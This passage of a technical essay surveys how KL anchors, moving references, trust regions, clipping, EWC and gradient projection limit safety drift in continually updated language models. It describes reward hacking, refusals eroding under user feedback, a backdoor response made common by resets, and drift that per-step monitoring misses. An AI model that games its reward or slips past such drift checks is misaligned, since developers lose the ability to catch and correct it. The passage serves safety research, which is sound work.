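An engineer should therefore limit the total divergence over a conversation or task instead of the average per token. A cap of 0.01 nats per token looks strict, but over an agent's task of 10,000 tokens it allows 100 nats. (Within one task these totals do add up, unlike the divergences of successive updates.)

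### How much of the argument carries over

Solomonoff induction cannot run on a real computer, and no language model weighs every possible program. The researchers call this the main limitation of their negative results. But they argue that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it should cause concern as real predictors become more careful.

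The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a trained agent can switch a real language model to a simple behaviour with little divergence from the reference. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that near-optimal policies diverge little because their descriptions are short. The harm was also mild, since a teacher's silence is condescending but not very dangerous.

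Safety training has already made many simple bad behaviours less likely in a vetted assistant than in a pure imitator, so switching to them would move the assistant further from its reference. If testers have examined how the vetted checkpoint behaves in some situation, staying close to it means staying close to behaviour they have approved. In situations they have not examined, the checkpoint's probabilities are partly due to chance, and a model can again stay close to it and still behave badly. The experiment used only a base model, so it does not measure how much protection safety training adds.

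On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to a picture make a classifier mislabel it. The reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to each token. A summary in which the teacher never speaks would presumably look strange, but the reader was not sure it would also have a low probability.

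A KL penalty can also fail when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then give a tiny probability to responses with enormous undeserved rewards. This raises its average reward without limit while it diverges very little from the reference and becomes no more useful. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, and they proved that in this case weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. They warn that future sources of reward may be different.

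### A reference that asks for help

The remedy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is to use a more cautious imitator as the reference. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

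Suppose one plausible model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a programmer refusing a request and 0.1 to the programmer complying, and another assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The cautious imitator refuses with probability 0.7, complies with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2. If all the plausible models assign the same probabilities, it never asks.

As long as the plausible set contains the true description of the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the cautious imitator is therefore also within that budget of the person. If the person would never do something, a policy with a finite budget can't do it either. By adding less likely descriptions to the set, the designer can raise the probability that it contains the true one to any level short of certainty, but doing so requires more questions.

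Cohen and colleagues show how often an imitator asks for help by simulating one that learns from a travel agent who picks restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent's choices. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability of asking tends towards zero, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite.

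Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, because the exact calculation is intractable. An ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but the four researchers hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. The imitator also requires someone to be available to answer questions.

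The remedy may also make a model less useful. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when it comes from steps they would never have taken. A reference that excludes unfamiliar steps would exclude some of these results. The researchers accept that their approach limits what a superhuman system could achieve.

### Comparing probabilities, or the situations a model reaches

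Measuring distance by total variation instead of KL divergence can make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 lets a model move ten percentage points of probability to the behaviour with the highest reward, even if the reference would never behave that way. A KL limit of 0.1 nats would hold a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference to about 1.2%, and an impossible one to zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward. If those actions are dangerous, the update makes only dangerous actions more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

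Another option is to compare the situations a model reaches over time, because small changes to single actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) penalises differences in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Suppose an insulin controller chooses equally often between a standard dose and a slightly smaller one, and an update makes it choose the smaller dose 55% of the time. The divergence is 0.005 nats per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the updated controller gives on average 100 more small doses than standard ones, an imbalance the reference would reach in fewer than one in a thousand such runs.

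They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, rather than the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts one. When CodeBot's refusals fall from 90% to 70%, the chi-squared divergence is 0.44. When the backdoor's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, it is about 100, although the KL divergence for this change is only about half that for the change in refusals.

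This measure comes with a guarantee about the true goal. Let r be the correlation between the reward used in training (the proxy) and the true reward, across the situations that the reference reaches. Then, with both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

If r is 0.7 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the proxy gain must exceed 0.71 standard deviations before the formula rules out a loss. The guarantee holds only if the model never does anything the reference never does. It also doesn't ensure an improvement, because in some problems no policy makes the formula's right-hand side positive. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee in general.

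They tested the penalties on four simulated tasks where optimizing the proxy can lead to reward hacking. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the controlled cars blocked motorway on-ramps so that the other traffic moved faster. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength (higher is better).

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
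|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Penalising actions prevented the worst outcomes but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The two approaches differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but they are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because its actions do not affect which situation comes next.

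The guarantee is weaker in practice because a second neural network has to estimate the occupancy divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network was undertrained, so agents still reached situations that the reference never visits, where the guarantee does not apply. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. They also note that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which developers without the true reward cannot do.

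Sometimes no penalty strength can prevent reward hacking and still let the model improve. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared a safe reference, a policy that hacks the reward and a policy trained on the true reward in four small grid worlds. They checked whether any penalty strength would make the penalised objective rank the policy trained on the true reward first. In a world where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, they found none in any of ten runs, whichever divergence they used. The policy trained on the true reward differed so much from the reference that a penalty strong enough to stop the hack also stopped the improvement.

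One proposed method instead checks each new piece of experience. It simulates some further training with and without the experience, scores both results by the agent's current estimate of value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. Simulating only one training step did not reliably prevent hacking, because one step barely changed the policy.

### Behaviours that disappear

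KL divergence of the updated model relative to the reference penalises new behaviours much more than lost ones. Suppose the vetted CodeBot warns about a security risk in one in ten responses to some request, and the updated CodeBot never does. The divergence is only 0.105 nats, whereas the divergence of the reference relative to the updated model is infinite.

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this asymmetry in models trained to solve mathematics problems. A program checked each answer, so the reward was correct, but after a while scores on new problems fell while the training reward kept rising. The researchers returned to the best checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, made it the reference and continued training with KL penalties of different strengths. Strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A strength of 1.0 prevented it but also stopped the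 model from improving.

Stronger penalties greatly reduced the divergence that training penalised but had much less effect on the divergence in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model concentrated on a few shortcuts that the reference already used sometimes, and dropped other methods that worked better on new problems.

Their remedy adds a correct answer from the reference to each group of answers the model learns from, and replaces the penalty with training on a mixture of the model and the reference. Training the best checkpoint further in this way raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 37% to 43%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 37% to 48%. With a different training algorithm the gain was smaller, and scores on general knowledge fell slightly. These experiments measured only skill, but a developer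 could apply the same idea to safety and preserve CodeBot's warnings by mixing examples of them from the vetted checkpoint into every update.

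## Fixed and moving reference models

An anchor limits drift only while its reference model stays the same. A fixed anchor keeps one reference through all later updates, but many developers use a moving anchor, replacing the reference during training with a more recent copy of the model. The penalty then applies to the distance from that copy, so the distance from the vetted checkpoint can keep growing.

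### Small steps and large totals

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. Suppose a coin that lands heads once in a million tosses is replaced with one that lands heads once in a hundred, which is then replaced with a fair coin. The second coin's divergence from the first is 0.08 nats, and the fair coin's divergence from the second is 1.61 nats, for a total of about 1.7 nats. But the fair coin's divergence from the first coin is 6.21 nats.

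The first replacement added little because the second coin still rarely lands heads, while the fair coin lands heads half the time. If heads are rare enough to begin with, the total can exceed the sum of the steps by any factor, so no fixed safety margin on the sum is enough.

With some other measures, limits on each update do add up to a reliable limit on the total change, but that limit soon becomes weak. If no update multiplies any response's probability by more than 1.01, a thousand updates can multiply it by no more than about 21,000. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the total change is at most the sum of the individual changes, but a hundred updates of one percentage point each still allow a complete change of behaviour.

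### Random and directed drift

Whether small updates accumulate depends mostly on whether they point the same way. Suppose a model's output is a single number drawn from a bell curve with spread σ, and each update shifts the centre of the curve by some amount d. The divergence is then

KL = d² / (2σ²).

An update of 0.001 nats shifts the centre by about 0.045σ. A hundred such shifts in one direction add up to about 4.5σ, and the total divergence is 10 nats because divergence grows with the square of the shift. The original model exceeded the new average output only about four times in a million. If the hundred shifts go in random directions, they largely cancel, and the total divergence averages 0.1 nats. The sum of the steps' divergences is also 0.1 nats, so it matches the average for random drift but is a hundred times too small for drift in one direction.

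Neural networks follow the same rule as long as the changes are small. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use the standard approximation

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where δ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in each direction. Doubling δ quadruples the divergence, so k equal steps in one direction produce about k² times the divergence of a single step. To be sure of staying within 1 nat over 1,000 updates, an engineer would have to hold each update to a millionth of a nat.

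Suppose each update to CodeBot may shift its answers to a borderline request by at most 0.001 nats from the previous version. If every update pushes towards compliance, the probability of complying can rise from 10% to 90% in about 42 updates. That would take about nine days if updates shipped every five hours, as Cursor's checkpoints can. The divergences between successive versions would add up to only 0.04 nats, but the final version would diverge from the vetted checkpoint by 1.76 nats.

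Online learning produces both kinds of drift. Which users write in on a given day is largely chance, so the effects tend to cancel out, but the effects of a lasting bias in the feedback accumulate. CodeBot's users object to refusals every week and rarely object to getting what they asked for, so the drift most likely to weaken its refusals is the kind that accumulates, which a limit on each step controls least.

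### What resetting the anchor does

Suppose a developer trains a model to the optimum of the penalised objective, makes the result the new reference, and trains again with the same reward r and the same penalty strength β. As for any KL penalty, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. After the first round,

π₁(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r/β).

The second round starts from π₁ and multiplies by the same factor again, so

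π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(2r/β).

After k rounds the factor is exp(kr/β), which is the optimum of a single round anchored to π₀ with penalty strength β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation. Ten resets at full penalty strength therefore lead to the same policy as one round at a tenth of that strength, although no single round looks weakly anchored.

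If β = 1 and a response has a probability of 0.01% under the vetted checkpoint and a reward one unit higher than any other response, a fixed anchor limits its probability to 0.027% however long training lasts. If the anchor is instead reset after each round, the probability changes as follows:

| Rounds | Probability of the response | Divergence from previous model (nats) | Divergence from vetted checkpoint (nats) |
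|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 23% | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.12 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 99.7% | 0.002 | 9.2 |

No round moves the model by more than 0.12 nats, and the divergences of the first ten rounds add up to 0.36 nats, about a sixteenth of the real total. An engineer who compared each model only with the one before it would see the divergence peak around round ten and then fall almost to zero. The model would seem to have stabilized, but the divergence falls because the change is nearly complete.

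In online learning, each round has new feedback, so the reward would differ somewhat from round to round. The exponent is then the sum of the rounds' rewards divided by β. Errors that vary randomly between rounds partly cancel in this sum, but an error shared by every round grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The derivation also assumes that each round reaches its optimum. Real training often stops earlier, which slows the process but does not bring it to an end.

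### A one-dimensional model

A simple model makes it easier to compare anchors. Let a single number x stand for how far the model has moved from its vetted checkpoint. At every step, feedback pushes x up by 0.02, and the penalty pulls it back towards the anchor by 0.1 times the distance between them:

x_new = x + 0.02 − 0.1 · (x − anchor).

With a fixed anchor at zero, x rises to 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, where the pull equals the push, and stays there. If the anchor is reset to the current model before each step, the distance is zero, so there is no pull and x reaches 20 after 1,000 steps. Most moving anchors fall between these two cases. In the third row of the table, the anchor is a slow average that moves 1% of the way towards the model at each step.

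| Anchor | x after 1,000 steps | x after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reset to the current model every 100 steps | 2.0 | 20 |
| Slow average, 1% per step | 2.0 | 18 |
| Reset to the current model every 10 steps | 13 | 130 |
| Always the previous model | 20 | 200 |

An anchor that is always the previous model has no effect on the drift. The other moving anchors slow it, some of them a great deal, but none stops it. The figures for the slow average follow from the equations that Zhang and Ba use for such anchors. Under a constant push, the gap between the model and its anchor settles at a steady value, here 0.18, while the two keep moving together, so a developer who monitored only this gap would not notice the drift.

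Real models have billions of weights, and the push changes as they learn. A fixed anchor holds x at 0.2 only for this push. If the reward advantage doubled, x would settle at 0.4.

### Why developers move the anchor anyway

A fixed anchor can hold back improvement as well as harmful drift. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with programs checking most of the answers. The KL penalty was very weak, at 0.0001, but they still observed that the KL term could come to dominate the training objective as the model moved away from its reference, which made updates smaller and smaller.

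Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and scores on the validation problems fell. Extending the run led to a sharp drop in competitive programming scores. The researchers then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, cleared the optimiser's stored state and resumed training with the same settings, and the validation scores rose again. They repeated such resets several times over eight runs. Compared with the original model, the finished model scored 14.7% higher on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. This training method became known as ProRL.

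The result shows that a long run with resets can succeed, but not how much the moving reference contributed. Each reset also cleared the optimiser, and in later runs the researchers added data, changed the reward, and altered the number and length of sampled answers. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped rising, or when the KL divergence suddenly jumped. Resetting after a jump would worry a safety engineer, because a drift alarm should detect a jump in divergence from the vetted checkpoint, and a reset returns the reading to zero.

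Ackermann and colleagues tested resets more directly by summarising Reddit posts. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and a smaller proxy to supply the training reward. They tuned the penalty strength separately with and without resets. The table gives the share of summaries that the large model scored higher than reference summaries.

| Model | Fixed anchor | With resets |
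|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Under the reset equivalence, a penalty of 0.3 with five resets should match a fixed penalty of 0.06. In a test, the two gave about the same proxy reward, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Weakening a fixed penalty step by step, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as with resets, closed only part of the gap. The equivalence predicts the final proxy reward, but two models with the same proxy reward can differ in quality.

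Their explanation is that many reward model errors occur on narrow peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. When training continues for some time after the reward levels off, the model being trained tends to settle in flatter regions, where they found the reward model more accurate, and the next round starts from there. Resets did little for a method that learns from comparisons without a reward model, which fits this explanation.

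Resets had no consistent advantage on a second task, following general instructions. They scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed anchor with the smallest model, but 27.1% against 27.6% and 49.2% against 52.8% with the other two. A penalty on the size of the reward's gradient, with no reference model, beat both methods at every model size. This penalty steers training directly towards flat regions, so some of the benefit of resets may be achievable without moving the anchor. But it does not limit how far the model moves from its starting point, so a developer who wanted such a limit would still need a fixed reference.

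### Coverage

There is also a theoretical argument for resets. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a model's coverage, the average number of responses one has to sample to find one with the highest possible reward. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six tries. Plain policy-gradient training (which makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward) then shifts probability to other good responses, so the best response becomes exponentially rare even though the average reward rises at every step. The best response recovers only after exponentially many steps.

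A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this at any strength. The model must be free to move far from the base to end near the best possible reward, so the penalty has to be weak. A penalty that weak has little effect until the probability of the best response is already close to zero.

Resets avoid the dilemma because each round can use a strong penalty. Each round makes a small, well-controlled improvement, and the next starts from there. If training solves every round accurately enough, the shortfall from the best possible reward after T rounds is at most

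β · ln(2C) / T,

where C is the base model's coverage. For most prompts, every intermediate model also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. The required accuracy becomes stricter as the number of rounds grows, since errors compound. Huang and colleagues note that the training procedures for DeepSeek's and Kimi's models also update the reference, so moving anchors are already normal practice in training before release.

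The full guarantees, including the number of training steps, apply to a simplified kind of model that learns weights on top of fixed features. They also treat each response as a single unit and do not cover long tasks with tools. A more important limit for safety is that "best" means best according to the reward. The shortfall shrinks to zero as T grows, which is desirable if the reward is right. But if the reward overrates a harmful response that the vetted checkpoint almost never gives, the same formula implies that resets will make this response the model's normal behaviour, as in the ten-round example. The protection of coverage applies only to responses with the highest reward, so it would not extend to CodeBot's refusals if users rewarded compliance.

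### The case for a fixed reference

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on training runs with one or a few GPUs, gives the opposite advice. It describes a failure called reference drift, in which the training reward rises steadily, the divergence from the reference grows without limit, and scores on separate test problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Anyone watching only the reward would think the run was succeeding. Verma recommends a penalty of at least 0.001, ten times ProRL's, and warns that refreshing the reference changes what the KL divergence means. If the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, Verma advises keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

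This is one practitioner's judgement, not a controlled comparison, and the advice is not entirely consistent, since the summary of the same chapter still lists a refresh about every 100 steps among the remedies. It is still worth comparing with *Scaling Up RL* because the symptoms are similar. In both cases, the divergence grows and test scores stall or fall. The NVIDIA researchers concluded that the old reference had become an obstacle, while Verma concludes that the model has begun to exploit the reward. Both diagnoses can be right in different runs, and the KL divergence does not distinguish them. The NVIDIA team could judge its resets by whether coding and mathematics scores recovered. The developer of a deployed assistant would need an equally trustworthy measure of safety before deciding that the old reference was only an obstacle.

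### Designs in between

A developer can use two anchors at once, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do for image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. In the methods they build on, a fixed reference becomes less useful as the model moves away from it, but a reference that follows too closely permits step-by-step drift and can make reward hacking worse. They therefore use a moving reference to calculate the updates and add a KL penalty towards the original pretrained model. They adjust the strength of this penalty according to the reward, to allow fast learning early and discourage exploitation of the reward model later. They report fast training with less reward hacking, judged by preference measures that they had not used in training.

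In the one-dimensional model, the moving anchor slows the drift and the fixed anchor limits how far it goes. If the pull of 0.1 is split into 0.01 towards the vetted checkpoint (the fixed anchor) and 0.09 towards a slow average (the moving anchor), x reaches 1.3 after 1,000 steps and never exceeds 2.0. With the weak fixed anchor alone, x would also stop at 2.0, but it would reach 1.3 after only about 100 steps.

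A slow average can also be useful without a second anchor. Zhang and Ba replaced the fixed reference with one and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions it answered using a search engine, from 29.7% to 45.8%. They also introduced a new way of estimating the KL divergence, so the gain is not due to the anchor alone. They show that the pull must not be too strong. In the one-dimensional model with a 1% average, the model starts to swing back and forth across its anchor when the pull exceeds 0.99 times its distance from the anchor, and the swings grow without limit when the pull exceeds 1.99 times that distance.

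Elastic Reset, proposed by Noukhovitch and colleagues and described by Ackermann and colleagues, resets the model instead of the reference. It keeps a slow-moving average of the model's weights during training. At regular intervals, it replaces the model with this average, then restarts the average from the original model. This keeps pulling the model back toward the original, even without a KL penalty. With a push of 0.02, a 1% average and a reset every 100 steps, x eventually moves back and forth between 2.0 and 4.0. However, users of a deployed model would notice each reset, because it would suddenly undo part of what the model had learned.

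A lifetime budget caps how far a model may diverge from the vetted checkpoint in total, whatever anchor it uses for individual updates. This is close to the drift bounds that Barez proposes. It would hold CodeBot to the same maximum rate of compliance after one update or a thousand, provided that the developer measures the divergence from the vetted checkpoint directly rather than adding up the steps. The main difficulty is that useful learning also uses up the budget. A CodeBot that had learned several new software libraries might have little left, and the developer would then have to stop the learning or approve a larger budget.

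Another option is to move the anchor only after a full review. Between reviews, the model learns while anchored to the last approved version, and an approved successor becomes the next anchor. The reset equivalence still applies, with k now the number of approvals, but testers have a chance to catch the change at each review. If they sample 300 answers to the relevant prompt each time in the ten-round example, their chance of seeing the harmful response at least once is 8% after the first round and 99% after the fifth, when it still makes up only 1.5% of answers. This depends on somebody thinking to test that prompt and recognising the response as harmful. Showing reviewers the original checkpoint's answers next to the new ones also helps, because a model that gives the response in 23% of cases may not look alarming beside a predecessor that gave it in 10%.

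## Limits on the size and frequency of updates

Besides choosing an anchor, a developer can cap the updates themselves. Most caps limit each update separately, but a few limit how far the model can move from the vetted checkpoint, however long it learns.

### What a developer can cap

One released update usually includes many training steps. In each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the training objective fastest, and moves the weights in that direction. The learning rate controls how far the weights move.

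| Capped quantity | What the cap bounds | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and gradient norm | How far the weights move | One training step |
| Distance from the vetted weights | Total movement of the weights | The model's whole life |
| Change in output probabilities | Change in behaviour on the prompts used in training | One round of training |
| Number of released updates | How often users get a new version | A day or a week |
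| Share of data from one source | How much one user can influence an update | One update |

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose length, or norm, exceeds a set value. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a maximum norm of 1, one step can move the weights by at most 0.0001, and a thousand steps by at most 0.1. But developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If clipping shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, Adam largely cancels the reduction, so only the learning rate still limits the step size.

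Clipping seems to protect safety only slightly. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless data and measured how often it then complied with harmful requests. The rate was 36.7% with a maximum norm of 1.0, 31.2% with 0.5 and 32.4% with 0.1.

### Trust regions and PPO

A trust region caps the change in behaviour by requiring each new policy to stay within a small KL divergence of the previous one. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that researchers designed trust regions to keep training stable, but people often interpret them as protecting a safe model from harmful change. In ordinary use, however, the centre of the region moves with every round, like a moving anchor.

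Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, achieves something similar more cheaply. In the form given by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, it maximises the average of

min[ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A], with ρ = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x).

A, the advantage, is how much better the response scored than expected, and clip replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good response more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad response less than 0.8 times as likely, brings no further gain. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them, because training on other responses changes the same weights and can push the ratio further.

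The limit is also looser for rare responses than it looks. Suppose CodeBot complies with a borderline request 10% of the time, and user feedback rewards compliance and penalises refusal. The penalty keeps lowering the probability of refusal until it is 0.8 times its starting value, a fall from 90% to 72%. In one round, compliance therefore rises from 10% to 28%, nearly three times its old rate. The next round measures its ratios from this new policy, so the changes compound. If every round trains until neither the reward nor the penalty pushes the policy further, compliance reaches 93% after six rounds.

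### Caps on frequency and on each source

A cap on the number of updates per day limits the speed of change only if the size of each update is also capped. With each update capped at 0.001 nats, updating CodeBot once a week instead of every five hours would stretch its rise to 90% compliance from nine days to almost ten months. But if the weekly update has no size limit and trains on the whole week's feedback, a single release could bring most of the change.

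A few training steps can be enough to make a model stop refusing most harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused every harmful request in their test and fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, which took only 25 steps at their settings. Afterwards it complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests. The main benefit of updating less often is probably that it leaves time to test each version.

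A cap on each source's share limits how far a single user can steer an update. Suppose an update averages the gradients from 1,000 users, after clipping each user's total contribution to the same norm c. No user can then move the average by more than c/1,000. Someone who controls 100 accounts can move it up to 100 times as far, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the developer can detect accounts that belong to the same person. The cap also doesn't stop a bias that most users share from moving the average. CodeBot's users, for example, object to refusals independently of one another, and each stays well below any cap.

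The developer should measure each user's share of an update by gradient size rather than by number of examples, because a user who supplies 1% of the examples could contribute much more than 1% of the gradient. When Bach and colleagues sorted 10,000 ordinary training examples by gradient norm, the norm averaged 16.8 in the highest group and 1.35 in the lowest.

### Distance in weight space

A developer can also anchor the weights instead of the output probabilities. The simplest way adds to the training loss a penalty on the squared distance from the old weights θ*:

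loss(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distance in weight space obeys the triangle inequality, so the lengths of the steps do add up to a reliable limit on the total. But equal distances can mean very unequal changes in behaviour.

Suppose that just two weights determine how CodeBot responds to the borderline request. Both are zero in the vetted checkpoint, and the logarithm of the odds of compliance is

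−2.2 + 10 · w₁ + 0.1 · w₂.

At the checkpoint, CodeBot complies 10% of the time. Moving w₁ by 0.1 raises compliance to 23%, while moving w₂ by the same distance raises it only to 10.09%. The divergence from the checkpoint is 0.073 nats for the first move and 0.0000045 nats for the second, but the squared-distance penalty is the same for both. To reach 23% through w₂ alone, training would have to move it by 10, which would make the penalty 10,000 times as large. The plain penalty thus restrains the harmless weight, w₂, much more than necessary and the dangerous weight, w₁, much less than necessary.

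Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to reduce catastrophic forgetting, gives each weight its own importance:

loss(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's responses with respect to weight i. These values are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, so for small changes EWC resembles a KL penalty on the data used to compute them. In the example, F is 9 for w₁ and 0.0009 for w₂, so EWC penalizes the same change 10,000 times as heavily in w₁ as in w₂.

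EWC penalises changes to each weight separately, so it misses their combined effect. If a thousand equally important weights all change in ways that increase compliance, the true divergence is about a thousand times what EWC estimates. Its estimates of each weight's importance can also go out of date. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, refusals had become 11.2 times as sensitive to changes along the most sensitive direction in part of the last layer. The corresponding increase for a science question task was only 1.2-fold.

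Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has protected safety unevenly. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, where models learned four tasks in succession, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 17.4% in one Qwen model but only from 44.2% to 40.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. On a second set of attacks, the Llama model did slightly worse with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%). Bach and colleagues note that EWC was designed to protect the weights that matter for earlier tasks, which need not be the ones that matter for refusals.

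### Steering updates away from safety

Springer and colleagues cite work showing that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety behaviour, while changing a random 3% has almost no effect. If safety depends on so few weights, an update in a random direction should nearly always miss them. If a model with 7 billion weights had ten sensitive directions, about one part in 700 million of a random step's squared length would lie along them.

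Real updates are not random, and Springer and colleagues prove that an update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still turn towards them. In the two-weight example, this happens if the new task's loss is −w₂ − w₁w₂. At the start, the gradient points only along the harmless weight w₂, but once w₂ has grown, raising w₁ also lowers the loss. After training for a short time t, w₂ is about t and w₁ is about t²/2. Divergence grows with the square of w₁, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, and a safety check after the first few steps would find almost no divergence.

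This theorem covers the early part of training and assumes that the new task's loss has curvature towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure that curvature in real models because it would take too much computation, but they confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also found that an update's overlap with those directions mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones in ordinary fine-tuning, but not in fine-tuning with adapters.

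One defence is to remove the sensitive part of every gradient, which would keep w₁ at zero in the example. But Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions change as the model learns, so a developer would have to keep finding them again.

*SafeAnchor* does this once per subject. It uses 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers to find the directions in each layer's adapter to which safe behaviour is most sensitive. On average, about eight directions account for 90% of the measured sensitivity. During training it removes most of each gradient's component in these directions, but removes less in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalises changes in the output probabilities on the 500 examples. After each subject it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts, and if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, it briefly retrains the model on safe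 examples. It then recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones.

Llama-2-7B-Chat learned medicine, law and programming in succession, with 5,000 examples for each. The safety score averages the refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Method | How it limits training | Final safety score | Score on the new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 91.4 | 38.2 |
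| Standard fine-tuning | No added limit | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | Keeps each subject's changes at right angles to earlier ones | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Vaccine | Hardens the model before training | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the finished update onto safe directions | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| Safety interleaving | Mixes in 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
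| SafeGrad | Removes gradients that conflict with safety | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | Combines projection, a KL penalty and monitoring | 85.2 | 61.4 |

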